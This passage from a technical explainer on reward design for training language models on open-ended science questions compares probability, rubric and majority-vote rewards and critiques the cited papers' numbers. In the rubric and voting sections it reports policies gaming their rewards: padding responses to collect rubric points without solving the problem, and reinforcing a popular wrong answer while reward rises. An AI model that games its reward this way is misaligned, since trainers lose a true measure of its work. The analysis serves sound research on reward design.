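Each update has two parts. The first part trains the reasoning, with an advantage equal to the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The second part makes the reference answer more probable after that reasoning, as in supervised fine-tuning, with a weight equal to the reward. If the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples but the reference answer is 6, the probability of "6" is low, so the update barely trains the policy to write "6" after that reasoning. Some earlier methods gave the second part a fixed weight of 1, which Zhou and colleagues suspect encourages answers that don't follow from the reasoning.

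Swapping in a new answer can change the tokens where it joins the earlier text, because language models may group the same characters into different tokens depending on what comes next. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the text one character before the end of the tag that opens the answer, where the grouping is stable. Cutting after the whole tag made training unstable.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on about 61,000 WebInstruct-Verified questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens. For comparison, they trained the same models with the judge that Ma and colleagues built.

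| Model size | MMLU-Pro, judge | MMLU-Pro, VeriFree | SuperGPQA, judge | SuperGPQA, VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 47.0% | 46.9% | 24.5% | 24.8% |
| 4 billion | 63.0% | 63.5% | 34.3% | 35.1% |
| 8 billion | 65.9% | 67.2% | 37.1% | 38.0% |

VeriFree did about as well as the judge or slightly better, without the memory and computing time a judge needs. However, the runs with the judge also included penalties for format and length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the judge with a probability.

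These tests are multiple-choice, but Chen and colleagues later tested both teams' 4-billion-parameter models on their free-text version of GPQA Diamond. The VeriFree model scored 16.7%, the model trained with the judge 15.3%, and the base model 5.6%. The two methods therefore perform similarly on free text too, at least after training on questions with very short answers.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how much it matters that only one wording of an answer counts. They collected several equivalent answers for each problem in a mathematics training set, and a small model trained with them did slightly better than one trained without them. Equivalent answers in mathematics are mostly different ways to write the same number or formula. Prose allows far more variation, so counting only one wording could hurt results much more there.

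### One synonym in a 30-token answer

Reference answers in Dr. SCI average about 30 tokens, several times the limit that Zhou and colleagues set. At that length, how the trainer combines the token probabilities matters a great deal. The n tokens in the reference have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each given the question, the reasoning and the earlier reference tokens.

VeriFree multiplies these probabilities, and RLPR averages them. Other methods add up their natural logarithms, which gives the log-probability of the whole answer, and some divide this sum by the answer's length. The table shows each reward for a 30-token reference when every token has a probability of 0.8, and when one token's probability drops to 0.01.

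| Reward | Formula | All tokens at 0.8 | One token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (VeriFree) | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ | 0.0012 | 0.000015 |
| Mean probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ | −6.7 | −11.1 |
| Mean log-probability | (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n | −0.22 | −0.37 |

A synonym can cause such a drop. The leiomyoma reference answer uses "tumor", and a policy that has used "neoplasm" throughout its reasoning may give "tumor" a very low probability. The sequence probability then falls by a factor of 80 (4.4 in log-probability), as much as if all thirty tokens had dropped from 0.8 to 0.69, but the mean token probability hardly changes.

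None of the four formulas can distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning, as a judge can. Suppose another rollout reasons that a leiomyoma consists of striated muscle, the kind that moves the skeleton, and the probability of "smooth" drops to 0.01. This is a serious error, but every reward in the table falls by exactly as much as it did for the harmless synonym. The log-probability penalizes both heavily and the mean probability penalizes both lightly, so the light penalty for the synonym doesn't show that the mean probability is the best of the four.

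The probabilities of later tokens in a long reference may also depend little on the reasoning, because the policy predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. After "composed of smooth muscle", the next word is almost certainly "cells", even if the policy's reasoning about leiomyomas was wrong. Much of the reward for a long answer can therefore come from tokens that any fluent model would predict, and averaging gives these the same weight as the few that depend on the reasoning.

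### Short answers and long answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compares these rewards on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. It uses two datasets of mathematics problems with short answers, MATH and DeepScaleR, and two datasets with long answers, NuminaProof (mathematical proofs) and Alpaca (general requests).

On short answers, they also trained with an ordinary checker that gives 1 or 0. They tested each model with greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable next token, and with sampling, where it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Each cell gives the greedy accuracy, then the sampled accuracy, in percent.

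| Model and test | Checker | Sequence probability | Mean probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 41.4 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 44.0 / 38.4 | 43.3 / 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 55.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 56.8 / 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 28.5 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 32.4 / 18.0 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 38.6 | 38.7 / 36.8 | 39.2 / 28.8 | 37.9 / 25.8 |

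With greedy decoding, all three probability rewards matched the checker or beat it by a few points. But when answers were sampled, the log-probability reward scored 7 to 13 points below the checker. This reward penalizes the policy very heavily for assigning the reference answer a probability near zero, so the policy learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers, and sampling then often picks a wrong one.

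Long answers had no checker, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the reference answers. They report perplexity, where lower is better, calculated as e raised to the power of minus the mean log-probability. A perplexity of 3 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens each time. The last column shows results for supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers, without any reasoning.

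| Model and dataset | Before training | Sequence probability | Mean probability | Log-probability | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.78 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.46 | 2.44 | 2.44 |

Llama learned nothing from the proofs when trained with VeriFree's reward. Before training, its mean log-probability on them was −1.29 per token. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶, and differences between rewards that small are too small to train on. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would not help much, because the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator would be far larger than the rewards. Taking the logarithm turns 10⁻⁵⁶ into −129, a number of ordinary size that still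 changes when the reasoning makes the proof more or less likely.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results clearly show that multiplying the probabilities doesn't work for long answers. Their tables only partly support their conclusion that log-probability is the only reward that performs well in every setting. Mean probability came within 0.03 of log-probability on every long-answer test and did better on short answers with sampling. Log-probability's success on short answers also depends on greedy decoding.

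"Performing well" on long answers also means less than it seems to, because the models trained on log-probability stopped reasoning. On NuminaProof, Llama's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, and Qwen's from 226 to 5, which is just the formatting. The models were predicting the reference almost straight from the question, as they would after supervised fine-tuning, which would explain why the two methods scored the same. Models trained on mean probability also stopped reasoning.

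The reasoning collapsed on long answers partly because, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference, so the update favored short reasoning from the start. On the mathematics problems, the reasoning also became shorter at first but later recovered. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse on long answers with a penalty for short reasoning and with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. Both kept the reasoning long but made the predictions worse. A model that was first trained to write the reference answers after some reasoning kept its reasoning but did no better than supervised fine-tuning.

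Longer training might change this. JEPO, a variant of the log-probability reward, averages the probability of the reference over all the rollouts in a group before taking the logarithm. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that it did about as well as plain log-probability, but they note that in an earlier study, JEPO ran for about ten times as long, with larger batches, and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

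There is little evidence on free-text science questions. None of the four datasets is a science set, and nobody graded the long answers that the trained models wrote. A model with lower perplexity predicts the reference texts better, but its own explanations may be no more accurate.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Judges and probability rewards treat the reference as correct. If it is wrong, a judge that follows its instructions rejects correct answers, and a probability reward gives higher scores to reasoning that makes the wrong answer more likely. The repaired Dr. SCI prompt also includes an instruction to check the facts, but it requires every key point from the reference, so a correct answer that contradicts the reference still fails.

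A judge can at least tolerate some flaws in the reference. It would probably accept "pneumatic bones" despite the misspelling in the archosaur reference, while a probability reward increases as the policy becomes more likely to produce the misspelling. A judge can also use a criterion as the reference, such as "significantly greater than 10⁻⁷ eV" for the energy-level question, and accept both 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ eV. A probability reward would measure how likely the policy is to write the words of the criterion, which don't answer the question.

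Probability rewards differ in how strongly they reinforce a wrong reference answer. Suppose four rollouts give a wrong reference probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.01. If the policy wrote out its four answers and a checker compared them with the reference, there would be a 98.7% chance that none matched. All the rewards would then be zero, so the wrong reference would do no harm. VeriFree gives the fourth rollout an advantage of only 0.009. With log-probability, the rewards are −6.9 three times and −4.6 once, so the fourth rollout gets an advantage of 2.3. That is more than twice the most a correct answer could get from a 1-or-0 reward without division by the standard deviation.

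Log-probability rewards also train the policy directly on the reference text, at full weight, even when that text fits the reasoning poorly. They provide a signal even when the policy would almost never write the reference itself, so the policy can learn from long answers, but it can also learn a wrong answer that no rollout would have given. A team that uses these rewards therefore has more reason than most to audit its reference answers first.

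## Rewards from weighted criteria

A judge that returns a single yes or no has to treat every point in the reference answer alike, so the policy's correct definition of a leiomyoma failed for leaving out where the tumors usually grow. A rubric lists weighted criteria, and the judge can decide on each one separately. Suppose the rubric for that question gave weights of 1.0 each to "benign tumor" and "smooth muscle", and 0.3 each to location, growth rate and symptoms. The policy's definition would earn 2.0 of the 2.9 points, for a reward of 0.69 instead of 0.

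The idea comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists of small yes-or-no statements. Most of the rewards below use atomic rubrics.

### How a model writes a rubric

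Half a million questions are too many to write rubrics for by hand. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes the criteria from the question and the reference answer. GPT-4o did this for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The model also puts each criterion in one of four categories. An Essential criterion is a fact or step the response needs to be valid. An Important one strongly affects the quality, an Optional one is nice to have, and a Pitfall is a common mistake.

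One of the science questions asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, so most must come from the question or from o3-mini's knowledge. The question also asks how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility, and the rubric makes an explanation of "immulcifiers" an Important criterion.

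The wording of a criterion determines how much the judge has to know. *QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts two criteria for a question about why ice expands. The first requires the response to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check by reading the response. The second asks for a "scientifically accurate explanation", so the judge has to know the science. The first kind suits a small, cheap judge much better, but it also holds responses to whatever the rubric's writer believed, even if they were wrong.

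Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much judges depend on being told the answer. Six inexpensive model configurations answered 24 open-ended exam questions and graded one another's answers. With a rubric, the choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. When Lin removed the official answer as well as the rubric, agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 is perfect agreement), and the scores rose. These results are evidence about consistency rather than correctness, because judges who all follow the same wrong answer would also agree with one another.

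### Separate verdicts or one overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* tests two ways to turn a rubric into a reward. With separate scoring, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average:

reward = (w₁j₁ + w₂j₂ + … + wₘjₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

Here j is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. The team set the weights by category, at 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. If the only criterion is "the answer is correct", the formula reduces to the ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

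With overall scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric and rates the response from 1 to 10, and the trainer rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. This takes one judge call instead of seven or eight and doesn't require anyone to choose weights. However, it hides how the judge combined the criteria.

Pitfalls are easy to get wrong when criteria are scored separately. According to a footnote in the paper, the team phrases them positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting one earns points. But the prompt tells the rubric's writer to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which describes a fault. One printed example, a medical pitfall, describes a response that "does not mention" the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. The other, about boric acid, says what the answer "must not" assume. Both have a weight of −1 in the printed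 rubrics. A judge that scores the rubric as a whole can work out what each line means, but a formula applies the weight as written. With −1, it would correctly penalize the medical fault but also penalize an answer for avoiding the boric acid mistake. With +0.9, it would correctly reward avoiding that mistake but also reward the medical fault.

### Results in medicine and science

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA Diamond. Overall scoring did best, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond over a judge that rated responses without a rubric or reference. A rise from 30% to 32.1%, for example, is a relative gain of 7%. GPT-4o-mini also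 graded the HealthBench responses, so those scores may partly reflect preferences the policy learned from that judge during training. GPQA Diamond avoids this problem because it is multiple-choice.

A further experiment shows where the gain came from. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and response | 23.9% |
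| The reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raises the score by 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric adds another 4.2. The score was 32.0% when the model wrote its rubrics without seeing the references, so much of a rubric's value seems to come from the reference answer it is based on.

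Removing the pitfalls or the category labels did not lower the policy's score, which was 37.2% with full rubrics, 37.2% without pitfalls, and 38.8% without category labels. Only cutting the rubric down to its Essential items clearly hurt, lowering the score to 34.9%. The paper also reports 35.9% for what looks like a similar setup to the full-rubric one, so a difference of about a point means little. These results give no evidence that 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 are better weights than any others.

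Rubrics also made small judges more useful. When Qwen-7B-Instruct was the training judge, the policy reached 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. When the judge had 14 billion parameters, rubrics made almost no difference (25.0% with and 24.9% without).

### The Dr. SCI reward

Chen and colleagues adopted the same four categories and weights for Dr. SCI. They had o3 write a rubric for each of the 545,000 open-ended questions. The rubrics average 14.5 items, of which 4.3 are Essential. The printed prompt specifies only 7 to 10 items, so either the team used another version or o3 exceeded the limit. The prompt describes the reference answer as ideal but not necessarily exhaustive, and allows o3 to solve the problem itself if needed.

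Their addition is a separate check of the final answer. They had found that policies trained on a plain rubric average collected points for explanation without solving the problem. The reward is therefore

R = (4.0 × j_ans + Σ wᵢjᵢ) / (4.0 + Σ wᵢ)

where j_ans is 1 if the boxed final answer matches the reference answer. Qwen3-4B is again the judge, and it also gives a verdict on every rubric item. It sees the policy's final response but not the reasoning that came before it. At 8,192 rollouts per step and about 15.5 verdicts per rollout, a step made up only of open-ended questions would need around 127,000 verdicts, which is one reason to use such a small judge.

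Verdicts on pitfalls need inverting before they go into the formula, because the judge is instructed to answer "Yes" if the response contains the fault. So j equals the verdict (1 for yes, 0 for no) for the first three categories, but 1 minus the verdict for a pitfall. Chen and colleagues define j as whether the response meets the criterion, which implies the inversion, but they don't state it. The judge's prompt is also confusing, because its first part defines "Yes" as the presence of the fault and its last part asks whether the response "satisfies the rubric criterion". A 4-billion-parameter model could easily answer the wrong question. A team could check for this by giving the judge a few dozen responses with known faults.

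### The archosaur question, item by item

The paper prints a full rubric for the archosaur question discussed earlier, which asks about the group's "plesiomorphies", including four-chambered hearts and air-filled bones. The rubric has 14 items:

| Category | Number of items | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential | 4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Important | 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Optional | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
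| Pitfall | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Final answer | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total | 15 | | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues describe the final answer's weight as dominant. It is four times that of any other item, but it makes up only 4 of the 15 points, and the rubric items together have 11. Some possible responses would score as follows:

| Response | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets every item and has the right final answer | 15.0 | 1.00 |
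| Meets every item but has a wrong final answer | 11.0 | 0.73 |
| Has the right final answer and no explanation | 6.7 | 0.45 |
| Is empty | 2.7 | 0.18 |

An empty response gets 2.7 points because it avoids three of the four pitfalls, such as claiming that crocodilians have three-chambered hearts. It falls into the fourth, which is failing to compare archosaurs with other reptiles. If someone forgot to invert the pitfalls, a perfect response would get 0.76, and each mistake would add 0.06.

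If the second and third responses in the table were in the same group, GRPO would favor the one with the wrong final answer. Chen and colleagues write that a reward above 0.5 generally requires a correct final answer, but they make this claim about an optional gate on the reward. They don't give a formula for the gate or say which runs used it. The weights alone don't limit a wrong answer's reward to 0.5 here, and they rarely would elsewhere. They do so only if the rubric items weigh no more than 4.0 in total, and on an average question the Essential items alone weigh 4.3.

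A designer who wants the guarantee can get it without a gate by setting the final answer's weight equal to the total weight of the rubric. Half the reward then comes from the final answer and half from the share of the rubric that the response meets, so a wrong answer scores at most 0.5 and a right one at least 0.5. But the reward also depends much more on the reference answer and on the kind of yes-or-no comparison that failed in the last section.

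The archosaur reference answer shows why that is risky. The question mistakenly treats inherited traits (plesiomorphies) as unique to the group, and the reference answer repeats the mistake. A trait that sets archosaurs apart from other reptiles should be a synapomorphy, one that arose in the group's own common ancestor and that its members share.

The rubric corrects "pneumonic" to "pneumatic" but keeps the confusion between ancestral and derived traits. Its first Essential item correctly defines a plesiomorphy as an ancestral trait, then requires the response to explain why the archosaur traits count as plesiomorphies. Another Essential item requires it to show how the same traits separate archosaurs from other reptiles. A pitfall then penalizes responses that label archosaur synapomorphies as plesiomorphies "for all reptiles", and without those three words it would penalize what the first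 item requires.

The question asks about archosaurs, and a careful biologist would probably answer that the traits are synapomorphies at that level. One could still defend the wording because the terms are relative, and a trait that is new in archosaurs as a whole is ancestral for birds, a later branch of the group. The biologist's response should fail the first Essential item and the final-answer check, which leaves it with at most 10 of 15 points, or 0.67, while a response that repeats the mistake can get full marks. With the heavier weight for the final answer, the biologist's maximum would fall to 10 of 22, or 0.45.

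### Six models compared

Chen and colleagues tested their reward in an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. Each run started from the same model, which they had fine-tuned on 50,000 responses. GPQA-General is their free-text version of GPQA Diamond.

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
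| Rule checker | 100,000 verifiable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Yes-or-no judge | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Plain rubric average | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Dr. SCI reward | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rule checker and Dr. SCI reward | 100,000 verifiable, 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

The yes-or-no judge seriously hurt performance. The plain average, which Chen and colleagues took from *Rubrics as Rewards*, helped a little, and the Dr. SCI reward helped more. The Dr. SCI reward also beat the rule checker on free text, but not on multiple choice. The combined run scored highest on both tests, but it had 53% more questions than the others. A run with 153,000 verifiable questions, or with a mix of 100,000 questions of both kinds, would have shown whether the mixture itself helps.

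Chen and colleagues tested only separate scoring from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which did worse than overall scoring in the original paper. Their final-answer check also uses the same grading prompt as GPQA-General, so the Dr. SCI reward, unlike the plain average, trains the policy to write the kind of boxed answer that the test grades. This may explain part of its 4.9-point lead on GPQA-General, compared with 2.1 points on GPQA Diamond.

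The free-text scores mentioned earlier also differ between two of the paper's tables. The table on supervised fine-tuning lists a GPQA-General score of 24.6 instead of 16.3 for what appears to be the same starting model, and 30.4 instead of 20.8 after training on verifiable questions. The two tables agree on GPQA Diamond.

If 16.3 were a misprint for 24.6, the Dr. SCI reward would have lowered the free-text score by one point and the plain average by six. A single misprint is unlikely, though, because the score after training also differs between the two tables. The 24.6 is hard to dismiss as the mistake, because it falls between the other table's scores for models fine-tuned in the same way on 10,000 responses (22.1) and a million (26.3). The scores before and after training are both about a third lower in the ablation, which would fit a stricter grader or some other change in the test setup.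 In that case, the ranking of the six models still stands. It is reasonable to use the free-text column to rank the rewards, but the size of the improvement over the starting model is uncertain until the team explains the difference between the tables.

### Does a wider spread of rewards teach more?

Chen and colleagues attribute their reward's better performance over the plain average to its wider spread. When they graded 1,000 random responses under each method, the standard deviation was 0.238 for their reward and 0.097 for the plain average, where most rewards fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that rewards so close together give GRPO weak advantages.

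However, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the spread, as we saw with soft rewards in the last section. Rewards of 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85, which have five times the spread. The argument would work for variants of GRPO that skip the division.

The paper's figures also count against the explanation. The yes-or-no judge's rewards had a spread of 0.124, wider than the plain average's, yet training with them ruined the policy. Rewards of 0 and 1 have that spread when about 98% or 2% of them are 1. Chen and colleagues describe the average reward as high, so the judge must have been accepting nearly everything.

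How much the policy learns depends on how much of the spread in rewards comes from real differences in quality and how much from the judge's mistakes. If the rest of the reward for the archosaur question had a spread of 0.097, replacing the final-answer check with a coin toss would raise the total spread to about 0.15, but the policy would learn less.

A rough calculation suggests that the Dr. SCI reward could still be better on this measure. Suppose the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently. The variance of one verdict around its correct value is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of

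√(0.09 × Σ w²) / Σ w

For the archosaur rubric, this noise is 0.084 with the plain average and 0.101 with the final answer included, while the measured spread grows from 0.097 to 0.238. Noise would therefore fall from about 75% of the total variance to 18%. The wider spread may well reflect a better signal, though the spread itself doesn't make the signal better.

These assumptions are generous. The 1,000 responses presumably answer many different questions, and GRPO subtracts the differences between questions. A judge's errors on the same response are probably related. The final-answer check is the largest source of noise, and if it were wrong 30% of the time, the total noise would rise to 0.137. A team could measure the random part of the noise by having its judge grade every rollout in a group several times and comparing the variation between rollouts with the variation between gradings,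 but this would miss errors that the judge repeats every time.

### Responses that keep growing

With the plain average, the policy's responses grew to an average of more than 8,192 tokens after 100 steps. They grew because another sentence may satisfy another criterion, and the formula doesn't penalize an unnecessary sentence unless it triggers a pitfall. Policies trained on verifiable questions averaged about 6,300 tokens and scored higher on both tests.

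Chen and colleagues say that the final-answer check reduces this "point-chasing", but they don't give the average length under their own reward. There is a reason to doubt that the check always helps. On the archosaur question, their reward can be written in terms of the plain average A:

R = (4 × j_ans + 11 × A) / 15

If all eight rollouts have a wrong final answer, j_ans is 0 for all of them, and the differences between their rewards are 11/15 of the differences in A. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this factor, so the advantages are exactly those of the plain average. The same happens if all eight answers are right. A policy that answers correctly 10% of the time gets all eight wrong on 43% of such questions, and on those, training encourages it to collect points as strongly as the plain average would. Qwen3-32B answered the archosaur question wrongly in all eight trials, so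 a small policy would probably get all eight wrong too.

With verifiable questions, a group of eight wrong answers provides no training signal. Rubrics can provide one, which helps if the criteria reward progress toward the answer. If they mostly reward coverage, the policy learns to write more. A team can check for this during training by tracking response length separately for groups in which every final answer was wrong.

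### Rubrics mined from web pages

Many questions have no reference answer to build a rubric from, but people have written about them online. *QuRL* (Wei, Zong and colleagues, 2026) mines rubrics from this material and reports a gain of 17.0 points. These details come from a third-party summary, Paper Notes' *QuRL*, so they deserve some caution.

For each question, the system searches the web and ranks the pages by how often people click on them. A small model condenses each page to its relevant arguments and examples, since the full pages can run to more than 100,000 tokens. The system then turns these notes into several rubrics per question, each covering both content and writing quality. It drops rubrics that give similar scores to different answers and merges the criteria that keep recurring. During GRPO training, a judge scores each answer on each criterion, and the trainer adds up the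 scores and rescales the total to between 0 and 1.

The training set had only 800 questions. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.3 on three tests of open-ended writing after supervised fine-tuning and 59.3 after training with the rubrics, which is the 17-point gain. Other versions of the training did worse:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.3 |
| Without the filter for rubrics | 52.2 |
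| Rubrics written without web pages | 48.9 |
| A trained reward model instead of rubrics | 47.7 |
| One fixed checklist for all questions | 44.0 |

The poor result for the fixed checklist agrees with *Rubrics as Rewards*, where a generic list of criteria also did worse than rubrics written for individual questions. But these tests measure general writing, and one of them is the team's own. When GPT-4o graded 200 responses with QuRL's rubrics, its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with human scores, though a fixed checklist did worse, at 0.20.

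The method would need changes for science. Clicks measure popularity, and a popular page can repeat a common misconception. The filter also selects rubrics that spread the scores out, but as with Dr. SCI, this doesn't show that the scores are right, because a criterion based on a common myth could separate responses very well.

### Directing practice to weak criteria

Averaging across criteria can cancel out a response's success at the skill a policy most needs to practice. Suppose a rubric has three groups of criteria, and one response has an advantage of +1.0 in the policy's weakest group and −0.5 in each of the others. Its average advantage is zero, so training does not reinforce the success. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this with a method called Rubric-Structured Reinforcement Learning (RSRL).

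Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups. Where possible, it matches the groups to six skills shared by many questions, such as explaining mechanisms or assessing evidence. Each training update then has three stages.

1. The policy writes four trial responses per question. The system scores each group of criteria and combines the result with the policy's record on the same skill, which gets two-thirds of the weight. The group furthest below a threshold of 0.75 becomes the target.
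2. The policy writes eight more responses for training. If the trial responses almost never met the target's criteria, it writes four of the eight with help. The system compares the policy's token probabilities under a prompt that describes the target with those under a neutral prompt, and shifts the usual probabilities slightly toward the tokens that the description favors. It then weights each response to correct for the help, and the policy learns the responses as answers to the original question.
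3. The system adds extra credit for responses that do well on the target. It cancels this change if it would reverse the order of two responses when the target and the overall average agree on which is better.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 100 updates on 2,460 science questions from the collection that Li, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *RubricHub*. A model other than the training judge graded the open-ended tests. One of these tests, *ResearchQA* (2025), has rubrics that average about 7.5 items and come partly from survey articles and partly from a model's own knowledge. The rows below include RuscaRL, an earlier method that shows parts of the rubric to the policy as hints and gradually withdraws them.

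| Training | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | GPQA Diamond | RubricHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.5 | 81.4 | 42.8 | 50.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 50.6 |
| Average over criteria | 69.4 | 84.0 | 45.2 | 54.9 |
| RuscaRL | 69.3 | 81.2 | 41.9 | 53.1 |
| RSRL | 71.9 | 85.8 | 47.6 | 55.0 |

The 7.60-point gain in the paper's abstract is over reinforcement learning without rubrics. RSRL's lead over the average of the criteria is about 2 points on three tests and 0.08 points on RubricHub, the test closest to the training questions. This average differs from the one in *Rubrics as Rewards* because it first standardizes every criterion within the group, so a criterion that only one rollout meets counts for more. RSRL also needed 12,800 trial responses on top of the 25,600 that all the reinforcement learning methods used for training, and a simpler method might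 have gained something from 50% more sampling.

The gains may not come from RSRL's design. On 128 RubricHub questions, RSRL scored 55.4 overall, 48.4 without the help in the second stage, and 48.5 without the extra credit in the third. Huang and colleagues read this as evidence that both parts matter. But averaging over the criteria, which uses neither part, scored 54.3 on the same questions, about six points more than RSRL with either part removed. The two parts may help only when used together, or scores may vary a lot between training runs.

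A separate measurement makes the second explanation more plausible. On 900 questions that triggered the help, it raised scores on the target criteria by only 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stronger help raised them by 0.013, but the uncertainty range for the difference between the two gains included zero. Help that barely improves the responses is unlikely to account for seven points. RuscaRL also did better than RSRL in an earlier comparison over 50 updates, scoring 44.9 against 42.3 on the weakest skill and averaging higher across all six.

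## Rewards when no reference answer can be trusted

Most of the rewards described so far depend on a reference answer, either directly or through a rubric based on it. Some questions have no reference answer, and an audit may show that others have reference answers too unreliable to train on. A team can drop these questions or base the reward on the policy's own answers, a judge that sees no reference answer, or criteria that a model writes without one.

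### Letting the policy vote

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses a majority vote in place of an answer key. The policy writes several rollouts for each question, a program extracts the final answer from each rollout, and the most common answer becomes the label. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Because the method needs no answer key, it can train on the test questions themselves.

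Suppose a question asks which gas makes up most of the air that people breathe out. The right answer is nitrogen, at about three-quarters, while carbon dioxide makes up only 4 or 5%. In this invented group of eight rollouts, five give the same wrong answer:

| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Correct reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | 0 | −0.58 |
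| Nitrogen | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Oxygen | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0 | −0.58 |

Seven of the eight advantages have the wrong sign. The vote rejects every right answer and accepts five of the six wrong ones, so J = 1 − 5/6 − 1 = −0.83.

Later votes are unlikely to correct the mistake. Even if the policy kept giving the three answers in the same proportions, nitrogen would win outright in only about 7% of groups of eight. But the update makes "carbon dioxide" more probable, so its lead tends to grow. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next. Once all eight rollouts agree, the reward gives the policy no incentive to change its answer.

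Voting works better when wrong answers differ from one another. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training with TTRL, 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label. In the breathing example, only one of the eight rewards is right, because the wrong answers come from a shared misconception.

The 92% is also less reassuring than it sounds. If all eight answers are wrong and only two of them agree, six of the eight rewards are correctly zero, but the two matching answers each get an undeserved reward, with an advantage of +1.73.

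The results in mathematics are mixed. TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 12.9% to 40.2%, though the model may have seen some of these problems in earlier training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that training on larger sets succeeded at first and then collapsed. Gupta and Joshi describe a majority-vote run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. They also cite a study of three models that, after training, could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems and newly solved only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed level or rose.

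A stricter vote can prevent some mistakes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives a positive label only when agreement is strong. If the rule required three-quarters of the votes, the breathing question would get no label, but a more widespread misconception would still be labeled correct.

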